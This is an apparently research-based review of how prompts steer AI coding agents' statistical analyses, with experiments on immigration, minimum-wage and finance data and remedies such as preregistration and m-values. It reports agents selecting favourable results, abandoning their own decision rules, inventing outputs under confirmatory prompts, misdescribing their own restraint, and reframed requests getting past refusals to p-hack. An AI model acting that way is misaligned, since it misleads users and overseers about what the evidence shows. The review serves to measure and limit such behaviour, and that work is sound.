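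The reviewers also disagreed about which analyses were flawed. The AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time, because both would pass most of them. The human check therefore supports the view that most analyses were defensible, but it gives little reason to think that the AI reviewer could identify the flawed ones.

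### When the verdict moves but the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers, and a prompt can affect either. The design layer covers the measures, sample, model and robustness checks, and the verdict layer covers the decision rule and the written account of its result.

Suppose an agent tests whether immigration reduces support for six social programmes. Five of its estimates are negative, but only two are significant. The hypothesis fails if the agent requires at least four significant negative estimates, but succeeds if it requires only that most estimates be negative. Two reports with the same code and numbers could therefore have opposite conclusions.

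Alizadeh and colleagues argue that varying the design of an analysis is useful, because it shows how far the answer depends on the method, but that agents need discipline in reaching a verdict. An agent that runs 50 models gives the user a better picture of the evidence if it applies a rule it fixed beforehand. If it decides what counts as support only after running them, it can select from the 50 results to argue for a conclusion.

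To test both layers, they repeated their immigration experiment with two other prompts, again running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. One prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The other asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

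| | Neutral prompt | Assigned belief | Request for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code estimates that were significantly negative | 19% | No detectable change | 26% |
| Codex estimates that were significantly negative | 23% | No detectable change | 25% |

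The belief made no detectable difference to the estimates. For both agents, the average moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the assigned belief. Claude Code appeared to include more countries, and Codex appeared to add more adjustments for country and year, but no single change in method was large enough to distinguish from random variation between runs.

The effect on verdicts is less certain. Claude Code's supporting runs rose from two of 20 to five of 20, which could easily be chance, but samples this small cannot rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in its support rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 38.

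The request for support had a much clearer effect on Claude Code. Its support rate rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed, so a comparison of the estimates alone would have missed this effect.

#### Decision rules that did not bind

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included an explicit rule, but only eight did when the prompt asked for support. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule then supported the hypothesis, compared with two of nine under the neutral prompt. Only three runs clearly loosened a standard. In one of them, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis had support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. But estimates from overlapping analyses often share a sign even when no effect exists, as the hurricane example showed.

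Missing rules do not fully explain the result, however. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection once the user had asked for support. One likely reason is that the agents did not apply the rules they had written. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

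Codex responded far less. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 16% to 5%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the change may be chance, but a request for negative results could also work by reducing the number of positive ones. Alizadeh and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the prompt had not steered Codex's choice of specifications, but it is not evidence for that.

The evidence for a separation between estimates and verdicts therefore comes mainly from one agent and one question. The 90% figure also reflects how well Claude Code followed instructions, since the prompt asked it to select supportive results. The danger is that someone will read the conclusion without seeing the prompt that produced it.

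### Why the experiments disagree about belief

Giving AI analysts a belief alone had a large effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment, a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues', and no detectable effect in Alizadeh and colleagues'. No experiment has directly tested why these results differ, so the explanations here are inferred from differences in design.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
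|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Sceptical and favourable | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and a neutral prompt |
| When the prompt mentioned the belief | At the start | At the start, with a reminder every round | At the start |
| Analyses per run | Agent's choice | 100, in ten rounds | Agent's choice, after writing a plan |
| Result compared | Verdict and p-value | One final estimate | All estimates, and the verdict |
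| Effect of belief | Modest | Large | None detected |

One difference is that Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, while Miao and colleagues compared the final choices. Averaging would hide an agent's selection of the estimate that best suits its belief, and comparing final choices would reveal it. Suppose two agents with opposing beliefs each fit the same 100 independent models to data with no true effect, and each reports the estimate that best suits its belief. The best of 100 such estimates is about 2.5 standard errors from zero on average, so the two reports will be about 5 standard errors apart. Even if every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.8, the gap will be 2.2 standard errors. But the average of all 100 estimates will be the same for both agents.

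This can explain only part of the disagreement. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the average models had also diverged by round 10, before any agent made its final choice. Bertran and colleagues asked each agent for one main estimate, but found only a modest effect of belief.

The ten rounds may matter more. All the agents could look at intermediate results, but Miao and colleagues required nine rounds of revision and reminded the agents of their perspective before each one. An agent that sees an estimate that conflicts with its belief then has nine chances to look for a reason to change the estimate. There was no gap in round 1, which fits this explanation. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a research plan first, which may have left less room for such revisions.

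Comparing AI analysts given opposing beliefs should usually show a larger gap in results than comparing analysts given one belief with analysts given a neutral prompt. If the two beliefs shift results equally in opposite directions, the second comparison would show half the gap.

The results may also differ because the studies used different models, but this explanation has less support. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same two tools with somewhat newer models, which may have been less responsive to beliefs, but too many other things differed between the experiments to tell.

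The simplest test would be to repeat the ten-round experiment without the reminders, then with fewer rounds, and record the average and the final estimate each time. Until then, the results suggest that a belief mentioned once in an ordinary request may have little effect, while the same belief could have a substantial effect in a long session where the agent keeps revising its work.

### Requests for a striking finding

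Users can also influence an analysis without naming the answer they want. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) gave four AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88%.

A single test fixed in advance would be significant in 5% of such datasets. An analyst who reported the best of about 15 independent tests would get a significant result in 54% of them. Reaching 88% would take about 41 tests, and 98% about 76. The agents may not have run exactly these numbers of tests, since their tests were probably correlated.

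Even a mild preference for low p-values has a noticeable effect. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a particular analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the p-value of that analysis, and otherwise reports something else. It still reports the analysis half the time when *p* is 0.5. If no effect exists, the probability that a reported p-value is at most *u* is

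2*u* − *u*²

At *u* = 0.05, this is 9.75%, the same false-positive rate as for an analyst who always reports the better of two independent tests.

To test whether agents have such preferences on real data, Gunsilius and colleagues restarted them on random parts of a dataset. They compared how often an agent chose its original analysis overall with how often it did so when that analysis gave a favourable p-value. Results varied between models when the researchers asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known study of minimum wages. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the p-value was favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification.

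Agents' accounts of their own restraint were unreliable. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had already used the data to decide which tests to count.

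#### More accurate models may be easier to influence

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether better models ignore irrelevant hints. They gave 14 models simulated data on the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. Allen and Peterson built in the true effect, which appeared after a delay and differed between groups, so they knew which conclusions were right. This is an advantage over the immigration experiments, in which a prompt could change an agent's answer without anyone knowing whether the new answer was worse.

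With the data and question unchanged, cues about which outcome the user would like moved the models' conclusions away from the truth. The leading models that were most accurate with a neutral prompt were often among those that shifted most.

Allen and Peterson suggest two reasons. A more capable analyst knows more defensible ways to analyse the data, so it has more ways to reach a preferred answer. Companies also train models partly on human ratings, which may reward a model for inferring what the user hopes to hear. They acknowledge the opposing argument that a better analyst should be better at recognising irrelevant information. Part of the pattern could also arise because a model that rarely finds the right answer has few opportunities to abandon it.

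Their models date from early 2026 or before, and a single simulated task cannot establish a general rule. But the high rates of false findings from the much newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol suggest that greater capability had not removed the problem by November 2026.

#### Invented results

A request for confirmation can also produce plain errors, but it did not lower overall accuracy in one test. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes how agents received the data, code and text of published papers and had to reproduce the results. When the prompt encouraged them to confirm the published findings, Claude Code's accuracy on individual tasks went from 93.4% to 94.1%, and Codex's from 62.1% to 74.1%.

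The average does not show a serious failure. When the supplied materials were insufficient to complete an analysis, both agents correctly reported this under the ordinary prompt, but under the confirmatory prompt they invented plausible outputs and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. This copying might account for some of Codex's higher score, because a copied number can be correct. Rerunning the code would reveal the fabrication, but it would not reveal whether an agent had chosen selectively among defensible models.

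### Refusals and ordinary users

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues (2026) ran 640 AI agent sessions on studies with null results. Ordinary instructions and hints about the desired direction usually changed the estimates only modestly. The agents tended to refuse when a prompt openly asked for p-hacking, but reframed requests could get past these refusals.

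These results fit those of Bertran and colleagues, who also found that beliefs mattered much less than active encouragement to search. The results also suggest that refusals depend partly on whether a request looks like misconduct. That is a weak safeguard in data analysis, because an exclusion may be legitimate or not depending on when and why someone chose it, as with the pupil who fell ill. An agent that receives the request after the user has seen the result often lacks this information.

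*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from inside Meta of what real users ask for, which experiments with invented personas cannot show. Meta's staff use an AI agent to help with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to randomly assigned groups of users. The agent retrieves results, explains measures and investigates faults, but people decide whether to launch the product.

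Most requests were mundane. Retrieving and analysing results made up 45% of use, and diagnostic checks another 20%. But experimenters hoped for positive results, and the agent sometimes gave them p-hacking advice, such as dropping the days that had gone badly. One user asked whether a treatment had been significant in any seven-day period.

That question raises the risk of a false positive, because a four-week test contains four separate weeks. If the product change has no effect and the weeks are independent, the chance that at least one week is significant at the 5% level is 18.5%. Counting every run of seven consecutive days gives 22 overlapping periods and raises the chance further. An analyst calculating each one by hand might have objected to the work or stopped early, but the agent answers in seconds.

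In Meta's system, the model chose which procedures to run, but fixed code computed every number it reported. Many AI analysts lack this safeguard, which protects against invented figures and many calculation errors. It does not prevent a misleading choice of dates, because the code accurately calculates the result for whichever days the user and the agent keep.

Daley and colleagues do not report how many sessions involved p-hacking, so it is unclear how common the problem was, but it occurred in ordinary work, without a researcher writing a persona to provoke it. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions made after the results were known, and tests extended after someone had looked at the outcome. Users may still search freely when looking for a fault, but launch decisions are supposed to rest on the measures, success criteria and duration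 the team chose before the test began.

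## An estimate of the freedom an automated answerer gains

A prompt can push an AI analyst towards an answer, but only as far as the data and the question allow. In this estimate, the freedom available to an automated answerer is the range of conclusions it could report while each analysis still passes methodological review. The freedom used is how far its reported answers move within that range for reasons unrelated to the data or the question, such as a user's hint or a preference for low p-values.

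Two answerers can have the same freedom and use different amounts of it, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol did when Gunsilius and colleagues gave them the minimum-wage data.

### The range for the immigration question

Miao and colleagues logged every model their agents fitted on the immigration question, which makes it possible to estimate the range. They used 60 runs, 20 each with a pro-immigration, an anti-immigration and a neutral persona. The runs produced roughly 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 had usable numbers and passed an AI review. Treating these as a measure of available freedom requires four assumptions:

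- They are a fair sample of the analyses an answerer could report.
- An analysis that passed the review is defensible.
- Every specification answers the question the user asked.
- The most extreme 2.5% of results at each end may be flukes, so only the central 95% counts.

Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative. The median was −0.0017, so support for social programmes fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The central 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. An answerer could therefore have reported strong evidence that immigration reduces support (p below 0.000001) or that it increases support (p of about 0.004). About 110 specifications had z-scores beyond each end of this range, so at least that many significant results were available in each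 direction.

By two measures, the choice of analysis could move the answer at least twice as far as sampling error. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the width of the average 95% confidence interval (0.014). Some of that range may come from a minority of very imprecise specifications, but z-scores adjust for differences in precision. The central 95% of z-scores spanned 8.2, about 2.1 times the 3.9 expected if the true effect were zero in every specification and the estimates differed only through sampling error.

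Each specification cost about $0.016. If 2.5% of them have a z-score above 2.9, someone drawing specifications at random would need 40 on average to find one, which would cost $0.64. For a 95% chance of finding one, they would need 119, which would cost $1.90. Specifications from the same run resemble each other, so a real search might take longer. It could also be much faster if the searcher knew which choices tend to give positive results.

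The opposing personas' average final estimates were 0.020 apart, about half of the available range of 0.040, and their average z-scores were 5.7 apart, out of a range of 8.2. Agents can also use much less of this freedom on the same question. Alizadeh and colleagues found no detectable change in the estimates when they gave their agents a belief.

### What each kind of choice contributes

Several of these experiments show roughly how much one kind of choice can change the results, but none neatly divides the range of results among exclusions, measures, models and decision rules.

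#### Exclusions and data preparation

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that most small decisions about observational data, such as leaving out a few records or transforming a variable, have little effect on the result. An analyst who wanted a different answer would have to combine many such decisions, which the blog calls slow p-hacking. It presents this as an intuition and says the question is open.

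A reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues fits that intuition. Their agents tried to recover 72 coefficients from the published paper that the human immigration teams had started from. The paper did not explain four details of its data preparation, including how to treat the code for unstated income and how to group education levels. Runs handled these details differently, which changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

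Without the original code, Claude Code exactly matched the published odds ratio, z-score and significance marker for fewer than 1% of the coefficients. But when the agents had the model specification, they got the sign and significance right more than 91% of the time. Differences in data preparation and software therefore changed most of Claude Code's numbers but fewer than one in ten of its conclusions. In some of these runs, the agents could also see the published results, which may have helped.

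The differences in data preparation that Cui and Alexander found in the Canadian appointments data also rarely changed the conclusion. But their experiment cannot isolate the effect of defensible exclusions, because some programs left out files by mistake.

Exclusions can matter much more when a result is close to the significance threshold or depends on a few groups. *When AI Analysts Disagree* contains an example of each. Paper G's main result had a p-value of 0.033, but the assessment found a problem in how the sample was constructed, and every defensible correction raised it to between 0.051 and 0.098. Paper E stated that leaving out some of the treated groups made little difference, but when the agents did this, the estimate fell to almost zero.

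An analyst can also try many exclusion rules, which greatly raised the false-positive rate in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations.

For the immigration question, the set of countries analysed was the second-best predictor of an estimate's sign, after the measure of support for social programmes. But Miao and colleagues give no figure for how much the estimates change when an analyst leaves countries out. Changing the countries also changes the population under study, so the choice of countries is partly a choice of estimand.

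#### Measures and models

Miao and colleagues estimated how each choice affected the odds of a positive estimate, adjusting for the other choices. To make the odds ratios easier to compare, the last column applies each one to a specification that would otherwise have a 50% chance of a positive estimate.

| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive estimate (95% interval) | Chance of a positive estimate, starting from 50% |
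|---|---|---|
| Measure immigration as a share of the population | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.16) | 10% |
| Measure the flow of new immigrants | 5.3 (2.8 to 10.1) | 84% |
| Pool all countries | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | 58% |
| Adjust for stable differences between countries | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.90) | 43% |

The choice of immigration measure affected the sign of the estimate far more than either way of handling countries did. Much of the freedom to choose the direction of the answer therefore came from the vagueness of the word "immigration" rather than from statistical technique. These odds ratios describe only the sign, so they do not show how much each choice contributes to the estimate's size or significance.

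The choice of measure can also decide whether estimates are significant, even when they all have the same sign. All 216 specifications for Paper A in *When AI Analysts Disagree* gave positive estimates. Of the distinct estimates, 58% were significant with the published definition of the outcome, but only 2% were with an alternative definition.

The choice of method for calculating p-values can have a similar effect without changing the estimate. Paper H's main result was significant at the 5% level with the paper's own method, but had a p-value of 0.23 under a test based on the study's random assignment. The immigration range probably reflects little of this freedom, because another AI agent checked each specification and corrected its statistical inference where needed.

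#### Decision rules

Even when all the estimates are fixed, an answerer can choose what counts as support. Alizadeh and colleagues found that some Claude Code runs planned to declare support only if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant negative effect. Some Codex runs instead required a significant negative effect for either of two measures of immigration.

The difference between such rules can be large. With neutral instructions, 19% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly negative. If every test has a 19% chance of giving such a result, the chance of declaring support depends on the rule and on how closely the tests are related.

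| Rule for declaring support | Chance if the tests are independent | Chance if the tests always agree |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of six outcomes significant | 1.4% | 19% |
| One test, chosen in advance, significant | 19% | 19% |
| Either of two immigration measures significant | 34% | 19% |
| At least one of six outcomes significant | 72% | 19% |

Real tests would fall between the last two columns. An answerer therefore gains most from choosing the rule when the results are mixed, and nothing when they all agree.

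After the request for support, the number of Codex runs using the either-or rule rose from one in 20 to five. One Claude Code run with an assigned belief loosened its rule to require only that the signs agree, and declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

The rise in Claude Code's support rate from 10% to 90% shows that verdicts can change greatly while the overall distribution of estimates hardly changes. But the decision rule may not explain the whole rise, because the request also changed the agent's methods. For example, the share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 60% to 22%, so the agent may have had different individual results to choose from.

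### A question with little freedom

The finance pilot with 150 Claude agents included a question whose answer hardly depended on how the agents analyzed the data. The median estimate was that the quoted spread had narrowed by 6.21% a year, with an interquartile range of only 0.43 percentage points. An agent would have needed an analysis that moved a typical estimate by 14 times that range to reverse its direction. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that the Codex agents agreed even more closely, with an interquartile range of 0.08.

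The quoted spread had a large trend, and there was little doubt about what the term meant. Agents still proposed their own measures and models, but choices such as using logarithms or the original scale made little difference. A large trend alone did not ensure agreement. All 150 estimates for trading volume were significant, but the agents disagreed about the direction because some counted dollars and others counted shares.

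For most questions, the range of results probably falls between the quoted spread and the range for the immigration question. Miao and colleagues chose that question because researchers already disagreed about it, so its range is likely to be wider than usual. When Aczel and colleagues' analysts failed to support a published claim, they usually found no clear effect and very rarely found an effect in the opposite direction. For a typical published claim, an answerer may therefore have considerable freedom to report that the evidence is weak, but much less to reverse the finding.

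### The cost of searching

Computers could run thousands of regressions quickly long before AI agents existed. The slow part was the skilled work of thinking of alternatives, writing the code and explaining why each analysis was reasonable, which AI agents now do too.

The human finance project involved 343 researchers and an estimated 27 person-years of work, or about two months per team. The AI version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent. If a person-year costs $100,000, the human project cost about 1,700 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different data and mostly different questions.

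Aczel and colleagues paid most of their analysts $100 for each reanalysis. Miao and colleagues spent about the same amount to generate all the specifications for the immigration question. Their figure equals the cost of 60 agent runs at $1.68 each, so it appears to exclude the cost of reviewing the results.

Lower costs make it easier to try more of the available analyses, but they don't add new ones. The benefit of a longer search also diminishes quickly. The largest of 100 independent null estimates averages 2.5 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 10,000 averages only 3.9. A hundredfold fall in cost therefore helps a person who could try only one analysis much more than a team that could already try 100.

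*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the risk of such searches depends on both the number of defensible choices and how much time and money it takes to try them. Studies of people offer many choices, but recruiting and paying participants and obtaining ethical approval discourage researchers from trying them all. Standard tests of machine-learning models are quick and cheap to repeat, but their fixed data and scoring leave fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents offer many choices and are also quick and cheap to repeat. The situation is similar when an AI analyst works on an existing dataset.

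### Why the estimate may be too high

The review may have been too lenient. Miao and colleagues told reviewers to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if the reviewers themselves would have chosen another. The reviewers judged summaries instead of code, and the human reviewers passed a smaller share of the agents' final analyses than the AI reviewer.

The effect of a stricter review depends on which analyses it would remove. If flaws are equally common among extreme and ordinary results, rejecting another quarter of the specifications would still leave about 80 of the 110 strongest positive ones, and the range would hardly change. But serious flaws may have produced many of the extreme results, in which case rejecting a few per cent of the specifications could narrow the range considerably. The overall pass rates are not enough to tell which is the case, because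 they combine both kinds of result.

The range also mixes estimands. The agents had instructions to vary the outcome, the measure of immigration, the time period and the groups studied. One specification might correctly show that a recent rise in immigration reduces support for public housing, while another correctly shows that people in countries with many immigrants are more willing to support pensions.

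Whether such differences count as freedom depends on what the user asked. A user who specified the outcome and the measure would have ruled out many of the 4,392 analyses. If the user asked only whether immigration affects support for social programmes, the answerer can still choose the outcome and measure, and therefore which question it answers, and the user may not be able to tell from the verdict which it chose. When Miao and colleagues fixed both the outcome and the measure, opposing personas still gave different answers, so some freedom remained. They compared only the personas' final answers in that test and did not report how much the full range had narrowed.

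### Why the estimate may be too low

The agents may have missed defensible analyses. About 20% of the human specifications for the immigration question used a type of model that the agents had not used. And 13.5% of the human results had z-scores outside the agents' central 95% range, compared with the 5% expected if the human teams had drawn their analyses from the same distribution as the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams, but it could also mean that the agents explored too narrow a set of analyses.

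The finance experiments provide clearer examples of missing options. On market efficiency, many human teams averaged relative changes or removed outliers, but the GPT-5.2 runs by Huang and colleagues never did either. A range built only from those runs would leave out the effects of these choices.

Using a second model helps somewhat. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the immigration range with Codex, 93% of the human results were still classified the same way, as inside or outside the central 95%. But two models can omit the same option, and they can differ in which options they list. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, models from two companies agreed on 74% of the matched options for estimation methods but only 60% of those for what to measure and whom to include. Where one model left out a decisive option, its assessment made the published finding look more robust.

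The largest omission may be the choice of data. Every agent working on the immigration question received the same dataset, but an answerer that can search for its own data could choose among several. Bertran and colleagues cite research on drug safety in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction or significance depending on the database and study design.

An answerer that designs its own experiment has even more options. In an experiment on AI agents, it could change the wording of the prompts, the version of the model, the rules for repeating failed attempts or the way it scores the answers. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, such a study can easily have thousands of defensible configurations. The answerer makes these choices before it has data to analyse, so the immigration range does not reflect them.

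## Trials of ways to limit the freedom

A wide range of defensible analyses matters less if the analyst cannot choose freely among them. Someone else can make some of the choices, the analyst can commit to them before seeing any results, or reviewers can check how the analyst made them. Researchers have tested several such constraints, often on people or on small tasks. Even while complying with a constraint, an analyst may have enough freedom to reach the conclusion the user wants.

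### Fixing the design and then the data

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues had 146 teams do the same task three times, with less freedom each time. The teams estimated how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected full-time work. From 2012, this American programme gave temporary work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

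In the first round, the organisers named the data source, a large annual survey, and explained who was eligible. The teams decided almost everything else. In the second round, the organisers also specified the research design. Teams had to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who were ineligible only because of their age, and estimate the difference between the two groups' changes in full-time work. In the third round, the design stayed the same, but the organisers supplied a cleaned dataset with both groups already marked.

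The effects below are in percentage points, and precise estimates count for more.

| | Few constraints | Design specified | Design specified, cleaned data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Middle half of the effects | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Interquartile range of the effects | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
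| Teams with a significant result | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Specifying the design reduced the spread of sample sizes by 90%, but the spread of estimates rose slightly. The estimates moved closer together only when the organisers supplied cleaned data. This narrowing is uncertain, because none of the planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the estimates. Even with identical cleaned data, the teams' estimates ranged from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65.

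The specified design worked poorly because most teams did not follow it exactly. Only between a fifth and a third of teams defined the eligible group as instructed. Some departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule required arrival before the 16th birthday. Others were plain mistakes, as when four teams included non-veterans where the rule called for veterans, perhaps because they had misread the survey's documentation. The teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get larger estimates, close to those that most teams later got from the cleaned data.

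Supplying cleaned data both removed defensible choices and prevented errors, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The first two rounds are also hard to compare. The organisers accidentally left an education requirement out of the first round, and they narrowed the age range in the second, so the teams were estimating effects on different groups of people. The teams answered the same question in the second and third rounds, so that comparison is more reliable, although by the third round they had also had more practice.

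Teams could still choose their covariates in every round, and their 435 submissions contained 333 different sets. In this study those choices made little difference to the estimates.

A user who describes a design in words has the same problem as these organisers. An automated system can compare the right groups and still choose the cut-offs, how to treat missing values and how to code each variable. Users can remove those choices by supplying data that the system didn't clean itself, but most people who ask an automated system a question have no such dataset.

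### Recording a plan in advance

Psychologists took up preregistration after a series of failed replications. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Registered Reports go further by having the journal review the plan and agree to publish the paper before anyone knows the results, so neither the researcher nor the journal gains from a significant finding.

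*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as expected if preregistration reduces selective reporting. But researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful or may test less likely hypotheses. Either difference could produce more null results even if preregistration had no effect.

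A plan limits analysts' freedom only if they follow it. Most of the economists in the DACA study departed from their detailed instructions, though they had no obvious reason to. Similarly, when Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents to support a hypothesis, some agents wrote a decision rule into their plan and then did not apply it.

An AI analyst could avoid some of these departures, because its plan can be a working program. It can write the code, test it on invented records with the same columns, register it and run it unchanged on the real data. The code settles in advance how to apply a rule such as "exclude pupils who did not complete the exam", which a person might write in a plan and interpret later. But the program may mishandle cases nobody expected, such as a pupil who falls ill halfway through the exam. The AI analyst then has to choose between a poor analysis and a departure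 from the plan, though it can report both results and say which one it planned.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a more detailed template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. Researchers using it record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the rules for failed outputs and the decision rule. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried.

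A simulation in the same paper tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 configurations, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could therefore use a pilot to pick three models that happened to agree, then present them as evidence that the finding was robust. Registering those three models after the pilot would not expose the selection, but disclosing the pilot would.

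#### When the answerer has already seen the data

A registered plan shows that the researcher chose the analysis before the official run, but not that they chose it before first looking at the data. In the tutoring example, an answerer could privately run all 16 specifications, find the one with a p-value of 0.035, register that specification and run it again. The p-value would still be 0.035, and the false-positive rate would be the same as without a plan.

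Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet, as in a new experiment. AI analysts mostly work on existing data and can explore a dataset in minutes. Even in a fresh session, a model may have learned the published results for a well-known dataset during training.

The owner of a dataset can restore some protection against analytic choices made after seeing the data by withholding records until the analyst has registered a plan. A reusable holdout extends that idea to repeated checks against the withheld records. Both methods require someone to control access to the data, which is impossible once a dataset is public.

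### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) presents a way to restore the protection of preregistration in studies where a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models, registers them along with rules for which future models qualify, and then runs the registered procedure on the first qualifying model released. Even if the texts are public, nobody can know in advance how an unreleased model will label them.

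To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by a person or an AI. All the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories in each pair. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

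The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether a configuration that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the next model released.

Most hacks failed on the next model released, 17 of 23 in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test of their own method. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model released before they registered, failed on Grok 4.20, the next one. When they built real differences into the diary data, measurements with the next model detected them about as often as repeat measurements with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

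The low thresholds make these results harder to interpret. With 100 diary pairs, a result needs to reach about 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 diary hacks did. The rest were small shifts that could easily disappear on another model.

A better measure of the protection is how often configurations crossed the threshold without any selection. In the diary task, 44 of 184 valid runs (24%) did so. Configurations that had worked on one model crossed the threshold on the next 27% of the time, so searching for a successful hack gave almost no advantage. In the review task, the rates were 12% without selection and 26% with it, which suggests that some of those hacks exploited weaknesses that several models shared. The method can therefore remove much of the benefit of searching, but an unselected configuration can still produce a false result.

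A researcher could register many configurations privately and publish only the one that worked. Some registries discourage this by blocking near-duplicates or by making every registration public after a delay. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not help much. Four of the six models released after the registration were open to at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher could try many more.

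The main limitation for an AI analyst is that the protection depends on the new model producing new data. If the analyst has already chosen which pupils to exclude and which regression to fit, the registered code will return the same number a month later, whatever model runs it. One could instead register only the question and the instructions, and let a future model choose the analysis. Thomas and colleagues did not test that version, and a leading instruction might influence the new model too.

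### Measuring how unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues propose leaving the analyst free and measuring where the reported result falls among the results that other acceptable analyses would have given. They call this measure the m-value, short for multiverse value. If *t*<sub>0</sub> is the reported result, such as a z-score, the m-value is

*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*<sub>0</sub>], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>]}

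Here *A* is an analysis drawn at random from a reference distribution of analyses that passed review, and *T*(*A*) is its result on the same data. Whereas a p-value is based on other data that might have occurred, with the analysis held fixed, an m-value is based on other analyses that someone might have run on the same data.

Miao and colleagues estimate the reference distribution with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. As in their immigration experiment, AI agents log specifications, and the method uses those that a reviewer approves. The m-value is twice the share of results from these specifications that are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same direction.

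Route A of the tutoring study estimated a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2.6, giving a z-score of 2.3. If agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same marks and four have z-scores of 2.3 or more, the upper tail is 4/200, or 2%, and the m-value is twice that, 0.04.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams that had studied immigration, using the agents' 4,392 specifications as the reference. Of the 897 analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random draws. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 17% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

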